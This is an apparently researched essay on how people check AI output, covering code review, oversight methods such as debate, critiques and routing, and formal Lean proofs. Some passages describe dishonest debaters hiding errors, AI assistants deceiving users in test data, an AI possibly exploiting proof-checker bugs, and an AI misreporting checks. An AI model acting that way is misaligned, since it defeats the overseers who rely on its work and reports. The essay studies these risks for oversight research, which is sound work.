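Catalini and colleagues expect computing power and accumulated knowledge to keep reducing the cost of automation. The cost of verification can't fall as far because verification takes human time, so more tasks should move into the runaway risk zone. They predict that companies will find it profitable to use unverified output for these tasks, because the companies keep the gains while other people bear much of the harm.

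Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses 0.5% of applicants, and each wrong refusal costs the bank $100 in lost business and the applicant $1,000. A check costs $1.50 per applicant and catches 70% of these errors. It saves the bank an average of 0.005 × 0.7 × $100 = $0.35, which is less than the check costs, so the bank skips it. But the check would save the bank and the applicant together an average of $3.85, which is more than it costs. If the law made the bank compensate wrongly refused applicants, the bank would have a reason to check.

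Companies do use unverified output, although this doesn't show that Catalini and colleagues are right about why. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure doesn't show how often they did so, and doing so may have been sensible for some low-stakes tasks. Lockey and Gillespie also describe a case where it probably wasn't sensible, in which Deloitte Australia apologised for a A$440,000 government report that contained several AI-generated errors.

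### What has happened to code review

Software offers some of the best evidence on how checking changes with volume. Programmers usually submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before the project accepts it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines public AI projects from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. It compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

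Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code. By June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others.

This suggests each line gets less attention, but it doesn't show reviewers are doing less work. If the volume of code they review grew to 2.83 times its former level and comments per line fell to 46% of theirs, reviewers would be writing about 30% more comments in total. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has fewer faults, or that automatic tools now find the obvious ones first.

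The share of pull requests that got any human review changed less. It stayed at about 80% for those without signs of AI use and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it seems to reflect who submits the most pull requests. There is no clear evidence that reviewers skip code because an AI wrote it. The researchers couldn't detect all AI use, so some of the code without signs of it probably came from AI too.

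People were much less likely to review pull requests from 42 accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of them. They reviewed fewer than 30% of these, down from about 50% in early 2024. Part of that drop comes from changes in which projects were active, since the share reviewed was about 40% among projects active throughout.

The volume has grown even faster inside AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If reading a day's code took an hour then, reading it all now would take eight hours at the same pace. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

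Anthropic also reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often, and presents this as evidence that the code works. The same trend could appear if staff were checking the code less closely. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Fatigue and loss of skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the underlying problem an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

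AI agents often ask the user to approve an action before they continue. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who get many such requests start approving them without paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. They cite user reports and earlier research on automation, but give no measurements of how approval rates change over a working day.

People may not realise they have stopped checking properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't expose the fault, and some misinterpreted evidence of it.

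Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers can't get far in changing unfamiliar code by hand without understanding it, but a reviewer can approve a change that has passed its automatic tests without understanding it. The reviewer may sincerely believe they have understood the change.

Using AI can also keep people from learning the skills they need to check it. *Comprehension Audits* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't finish significantly faster. These results concern short-term learning and don't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

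*The Institutional Window* (2026) models the longer term. It assumes that people gain skill when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose skill through the cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on at least this share of cases:

*h* = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people learn from its failures, and γ is the rate at which skill fades. If φ is ten times γ and the AI fails on 10% of cases, people have to work on half of the cases themselves to keep their skill. If it fails on 1%, they have to work on 91%. So the less often the AI fails, the less of the work it can take over without people losing skill.

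The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* also shows that if people learn something from checking correct output, the required share still rises as the AI improves, but the rise can be very small. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as working on a failure, the share in this example rises from about 15% to 17%. Experiments that measured how much people learn from checking correct output would therefore help employers decide how much work to keep assigning to people.

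Organisations can lose skill even if no individual does. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, warn that expert reviewers may resign, and that their junior replacements may trust AI more and approve its work faster. Catalini and colleagues add that companies that automate entry-level work also remove the jobs where future experts learn.

### Tests and monitoring instead of reading

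If people can't read everything and read badly when errors are rare, perhaps they shouldn't try to read it all. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described the steps by which organisations adopt AI. *Comprehension Audits* quotes his account of the most advanced step, in which hundreds or thousands of agents run while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". People set the goals, automatic checks examine the code, and someone steps in when a problem appears. Cherny places Anthropic one step below this and moving towards it.

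There is a good case for this approach. Programmers already rely on compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions that almost nobody reads. In Lijo's model, a worker should stop reading once errors are rare enough. Results can also be easier to check than code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of 1,000. Anthropic can confirm the improvement by counting those errors, without anybody reading every fix. But the count wouldn't show whether a fix had broken something else.

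Automatic review can catch some of what people miss. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, all of which its engineers had missed, and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. The rest would have got past both the engineers and the reviewer.

People trust compilers because they apply fixed rules and decades of use have exposed most of their faults. A language model can misunderstand what its user wanted and write code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. *Comprehension Audits* argues that automatic review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that such review is adequate.

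Monitoring by exception also works only if failures are visible. A website crash sets off an alarm within seconds, and engineers can often undo the change that caused it. But when a payroll program underpays a few people, the error goes undetected until one of them notices.

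## AI help for human checkers

Many errors, like the underpaid wages in the payroll example, trigger no warning, so someone has to check for them. An AI can help by writing a critique that points to possible flaws in an answer, or two models can debate the answer in front of a human judge. An AI can also pass people only the items it is unsure about, or divide a long task into parts for them to check separately. These methods all leave some decisions to a person, so they help only if that person can judge what the AI gives them.

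### An early success and a second look

These methods are for questions whose answers nobody knows, but researchers need questions with known answers to measure how well the methods work. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people do the task with help from the model but not from the experts, who then assess the result.

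Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, using an answer key instead of experts. People chatted freely with a model that is now long out of date, then answered four-option questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The others concerned 5,000-word stories and had a five-minute limit.

| | MMLU | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
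| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants developed some sensible habits. They asked the model for facts before asking for its answer, and asked about each option in a new conversation. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

The experiment was easier than real checking because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which habits worked. Each group had only four people, after Bowman and colleagues excluded the one who did best without help. The participants were often too confident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached 99%, the highest confidence the scale allowed, but about 16 of those answers were wrong.

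Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation.

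A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the whole result. If people alone got 57% right and guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. Suppose they answered those themselves and accepted the model's answers to the other 57%, of which it got 57% right. Their accuracy would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The calculation assumes that the model did as well on the questions people didn't know as on the others, which may overestimate the model.

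For the stories, by contrast, the same calculation gives about 72%, somewhat below the actual 77%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Nobody knew the plots in advance, but people could check a quotation against the text.

A person can answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest, but this stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. This strategy also falls short of the goal Bowman described in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that the person should end up fully understanding why an answer is correct.

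Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with the same kinds of questions as in their main experiment. Few participants could answer these questions without help. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions after chatting with a model. The model alone got 75% right, and people with its help got 69%. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. But the arguments helped people on questions the model got wrong.

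The comparison may have been unfair to the participants. The published paper names GPT-3.5 as the model they chatted with, but the extended version by Recchia and colleagues describes the 75% as GPT-4's accuracy. If both are right, participants had help from a weaker model than the one they were compared with. Still, the result fits a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that when the AI was better than people at a task, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone.

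### Critiques

A model can help a checker by writing a critique, which is a list of possible flaws in an answer. The checker decides whether each flaw is real, then accepts, corrects or rejects the answer. Suppose the café owner gets an answer that the supplier can cancel without notice. The critique might include the claim that clause 14 requires 30 days' notice. The owner might never have found clause 14 in a long contract but can read it in a minute.

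This assumes the checker can recognise a real flaw once someone points to it. If clause 14 applies only to late payments, the objection is wrong, and the owner has to notice that too.

OpenAI tested AI-written critiques in 2022 and 2024. In the 2022 work, Saunders and colleagues found that these critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) recount in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were harder to critique, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Better models therefore don't automatically make checking easier.

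In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. According to a summary by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. Finding more real problems also meant inventing more false ones.

False objections can cancel out the benefit of real ones. Suppose 10 of 100 yes-or-no answers are wrong. An AI critic objects to 8 of the wrong answers and to 27 of the 90 correct ones. If the checker judges 70% of the objections correctly, they fix 5.6 errors on average but reject 8.1 correct answers, so they would have done better without the critic. The critic would help only if the checker judged more than 77% of the objections correctly.

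### Debates

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the checker an argument on each side. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Developers can also use the verdicts to train the models.

A debate can narrow a large question to a small one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine one model defending a long piece of code while another attacks it. The attacker claims that a function gives a wrong result, and the defender traces through it step by step. The attacker then disputes one step, which depends on a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

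Debate relies on a lie being harder to defend than to expose, and on the judge being able to settle the final narrow point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from early experiments. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see, and judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser arguing for one answer. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setting. But Kenton and colleagues found the same year that judges with a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly when the debaters had no extra information.

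The single adviser in such experiments usually argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right only half the time. A model in ordinary use may be right far more often. So even if judges do better with a debate than with this adviser, that doesn't show they would do better than by accepting a good model's answer.

Carro and colleagues ran newer experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

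Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, and fell from 51% to 49% with a single adviser. But the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and with about 100 people per experiment, 58% is not clearly better than a coin toss. In two other experiments in which people read debates, accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. The results suggest that debates help people somewhat. However, GPT-5.2 got 85% right before reading any debate, so a person who asked it would have done much better than the judges.

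After a debate, people were more likely to be right when they were more confident. Across two of the experiments, participants were right 61% of the time overall but 74% of the time when they reported at least 75% confidence. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

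Jain and colleagues tried a simpler debate in a fact-checking task, showing people two complete AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts. The reports neither helped nor misled people. They were twice as long as any other form of help in the study, so people may have ignored them.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Routing divides the work between people and an AI. The AI answers every item and attaches a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the AI's answer stands, and people answer the remaining items. Compared with using the AI alone, the change in accuracy is

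share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

Routing therefore assumes that people do better than the AI on items where its confidence is low. It also does not catch errors the AI makes confidently.

Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which people had to rate as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, however, people got 71.3% right and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people changed accuracy by

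(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

which brought it to 89.3%. This may be slightly optimistic, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences.

They then tried nine kinds of AI assistance on the difficult sentences. Only one, which showed the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. It raised individuals' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People given this help did better than unaided people when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences it got wrong. Irons and colleagues found a similar result when they compared evidence with AI explanations.

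In another round, Jain and colleagues combined routing with this evidence and reached 91.3% accuracy. Participants from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a later round with more experienced participants, routing still helped but the evidence no longer did. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy in that round.

### Why routing helped less on other tasks

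Jain also directed a broader study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, reasoning puzzles, web research and long stories. Three of the sources were sets of conversations or activity logs in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. More than 420 people took part, and three to five of them answered each item without AI assistance from the researchers. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

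Xu and colleagues left out one source because the model got 98% of its items right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds and tested routing on the other 952. The model got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. The best routing methods got 69.3%, or four more items than the model. The study had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so it doesn't show whether the gain was real.

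People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which items to send to people. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

The two studies sent similar shares of difficult items to people, but only in the fact-checking study did people do better than the AI on them:

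| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Share of items in the low-confidence group | 15% | 13% |
| AI's accuracy on those items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People's accuracy on those items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Accuracy with the best routing | 89.3% | 69.3% |

If Xu and colleagues had sent people every item in the low-confidence group, accuracy would have fallen by about 0.3 points. Their best methods did slightly better by choosing more selectively which items to send.

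The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A member of the public with a search engine can often check a factual sentence, but rarely a graduate-level chemistry problem. Routing raised accuracy on Xu and colleagues' web research questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in the fact-checking study, but this amounted to only three more correct answers out of 180. Specialists might have done better on the harder tasks.

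The researchers also found signs that people and the model detect different threats. In one set of conversations, people caught an assistant steering a user towards revealing someone's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links. Sending each kind of threat to whichever detects it best might work better than relying on confidence. But the researchers noticed these patterns after seeing the results, so the patterns would need to be tested on new items.

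### Showing two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the low-confidence items by showing them the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before they gave their own. On the 122 test items, individuals' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was smaller for majority votes, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Most of the improvement came from items the model had already got right:

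| | People alone | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

With three responses per item, people gave about 36 more correct answers in total, 24 of them on items the model had got right. The improvement on the other items was small enough to be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

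The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long story. On tedious puzzles, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, most unaided people were right but most people who saw two wrong suggestions were not.

### Dividing a task into parts

A checker who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge its parts. Xu and colleagues tested this on the same low-confidence items:

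1. GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine subtasks, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer.
2. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total.
3. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

Splitting a task into subtasks assumes that the parts add up to the whole and that people can judge each part without the rest of the context. It worked fairly well for web research questions that required several separate facts, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Accuracy also rose on the stories, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model handled almost all of those subtasks itself and would have scored 62.5% alone. Over all 122 items, however, majority-vote accuracy fell from 35.2% to 29.5%.

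The method failed on all 17 deception items. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening topics such as weeds and ways to keep cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so answering all ten correctly couldn't expose the tutor. On difficult science questions, only one of 12 final answers was right, compared with half for people alone. The model was sometimes wrong even when it was confident in every step.

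Even when someone divides an argument into sensible steps, people may judge those steps inconsistently. In 2020, Saunders and colleagues showed each judge a single step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debates are harder to judge when the arguments are long. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

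For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two different primes. A computer can quickly show, without finding the factors, that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which one, because a method for finding it would also factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers of this size. If the rules require the honest debater to challenge one range, a random choice has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

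The judge can't reject every argument nobody fully understands. If the number were prime, an honest debater could make the same million claims, and the opponent would also fail to find a false one. In this example, the judge could use the quick test instead, but many real questions have no such test.

A 2024 proposal requires the debater to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, though the person checks only a few. An honest debater can then win without an impossible amount of work. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce.

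Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate, between a prover and an estimator. The prover divides a claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins.

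In the example, the estimator could give each of the million claims a 99.9999% chance of being true, which allows for one false claim among them. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, so the dishonest argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

However, this kind of debate also rejects some correct arguments. Even if the number were prime, the argument would depend on all million claims, and a tiny doubt about each would be enough to undermine it. An honest prover therefore needs at least one stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities. For a piece of code, this might be a large set of overlapping tests that together provide good evidence even if a few are unreliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues'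 original proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of them found and corrected the error.

The theory of debate barely addresses judges who make mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers any question, and looks for ways to consult it as rarely as possible. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues that a judge may need to inspect only a very small part of a debate. These results could save a lot of human time, but only if the judge is right about the small part they read.

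### Proofs for a checker who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues allow for human error in a procedure based on interactive proofs. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier question a powerful prover that may be lying. In their version, a language model is the prover and a person is the verifier. The person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person checks them. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a level fixed in advance. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out.

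The procedure can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, no matter how the model answers. But someone must first establish how often a check could pass a false claim and how often the person could make a mistake when doing the check.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one. A randomly chosen check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the problem. Even an organiser who never made a mistake would need 149 such checks for a 95% chance of finding it, because some checks would repeat earlier ones. Checking all 50 in order would be quicker. More checks also make an organiser who sometimes errs more likely to reject a correct schedule. If the organiser carries out 99% of checks correctly and rejects the schedule after any apparent failure, a correct schedule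 has only a 22% chance of passing all 149.

Random checks work much better when each one is likely to expose an error. Suppose a model multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers). A person can test the result using a random column of zeros and ones, which takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. Each test exposes a wrong result at least half the time, so the chance that five tests all miss it is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. If the person makes a mistake in one of every 100 checks, a correct result would pass all five tests about 95% of the time.

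This depends on the mathematics of the task. Nobody knows of a similar test for whether the café's supplier can cancel its contract, or whether a company should enter a new market. Zhang and colleagues also tried their approach only in simulations, with a second language model as the verifier, so they did not measure how reliably people would carry out the checks.

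## Tests, formal proofs and model judges

A computer can run the random test of a matrix product without anyone looking at the matrices. When a machine does the checking, people have to judge the criterion for correctness instead of each output, and they have to trust the program that applies it. A mistake in the criterion or the program affects every output the machine checks.

### Code that passes its tests

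Suppose the bank calculates interest by the day and asks a coding agent for a function that recognises leap years. A leap year is divisible by 4, but a year that ends a century must also be divisible by 400. The agent's function checks only for divisibility by 4. It passes sensible tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024, but wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. Since the function is right about every year from 1901 to 2099, no test using dates from the bank's current loans would expose the fault.

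The calendar repeats every 400 years, so a computer could test all 400 cases, and three would fail. Most functions have far more possible inputs. One that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to test them all, so somebody has to choose which ones to test.

Increasingly, the agent makes that choice. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI for code, so the AI produces both together. If the agent treats every fourth year as a leap year, its function and its test will both wrongly count 2100 as one, and the function will pass. The tests are then no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they match the intended behaviour, which may take as much effort as checking the code. Wang and colleagues still find tests useful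 for stating a requirement once, so that people don't have to check it again after every change.

Even good tests measure only part of what a project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, care about. In 2025, METR found a gap between agents' test results and people's judgements of their work. People had written those tests, so AI-written tests can't explain the gap. Length may be one reason maintainers object to code that works. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, Wang and colleagues found that agents' changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions, even for agents with high success rates. The tests don't account for the work of reading and maintaining the extra lines.

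### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof can cover every case. One line of algebra, 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), shows that the sum of two even numbers is always even, which no number of tests could show. In a formal proof, a computer can check every step against the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) introduces Lean, the system mathematicians use most for formal proofs. An author writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Fluent writing can't get a bad proof accepted, and the check is the same whether the author is a person or a model.

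The hard part used to be writing such proofs. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the release as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need almost 24 working years to read it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which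 would take five or six working weeks to read at the same pace.

Computers were much faster. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on powerful machines, one checking program accepted the long version in just over three minutes and another in 28 minutes.

### What people still had to confirm

The kernel establishes that a proof's conclusion follows from its axioms, the assumptions that it doesn't prove. It can't tell whether the conclusion means what people think it means. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after confirming four things:

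| What had to be true | How people confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
| The files compile | Dozens of people compiled them and got the same exported proof |
| The files prove that statement and not another | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| Every step is valid | Several independent programs checked the exported proof |

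Only the first of these relies on people reading mathematics, and here there was very little to read. In ordinary notation, the formal statement is

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(*s*) = ½

where *s* is a complex number and Re(*s*) is its real part. The statement belongs to Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that people have built up over years. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it got there, more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

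A small mistake in a formal statement can change its meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, the kernel would accept a proof of it, because Fermat settled that case in the 17th century.

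Formal proofs sometimes prove less than the advertised theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper's main result would settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

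Some statements are also far too long to check at a glance. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are correct. This is reasonable evidence, since a careless definition would often make the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, but it doesn't rule out a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

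The axioms need checking too, because an author could make the kernel accept any theorem by adding it as an axiom. Rubinstein and Sutherland each confirmed that Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Both ran their checks with Claude Code, and Claude had also helped write the proof. A false report from Claude could in principle have misled them, but other people compiled the same files and got the same result.

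The program that checks a formal proof can itself have bugs. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checking programs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. In response, Breitner built con-leche, a checking program with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Some program has to check that proof too, so people still have to trust a computer. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs written by different people in different programming languages, which are unlikely to all share the same bug.

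### A correct proof that people don't yet understand

Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a version in ordinary language would have been about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge had joked that it was over 250,000, and later admitted making the Lean version longer than necessary.

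Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. The second draft, dated two days after the release, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further claims. It proves none of these outright, so the reader still has to rely on the Lean code for them. People can therefore know that the theorem is true without being able to understand why.

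Whether that is enough depends on why people want a proof. Ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. An AI can produce the solution without that process, and the medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts will damage the process itself.

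The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has taken a similar position. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification alone doesn't satisfy the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something people can share and understand, and by that definition Alpöge's wouldn't count as one yet.

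Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards for understanding have always changed. For example, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to gradually interpret what AI systems produce, as they already do with long human proofs.

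Someone who only needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can still rely on the checks. But the kernel doesn't provide an explanation, which a reader would need to use the proof's ideas on another problem.

### Proofs about software

Formal proof also works for programs, where it can guarantee something about every input instead of testing a sample. Such proofs used to take so much work that few projects attempted them. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If AI can write proofs about programs as readily as it now writes mathematical ones, many more projects could have them.

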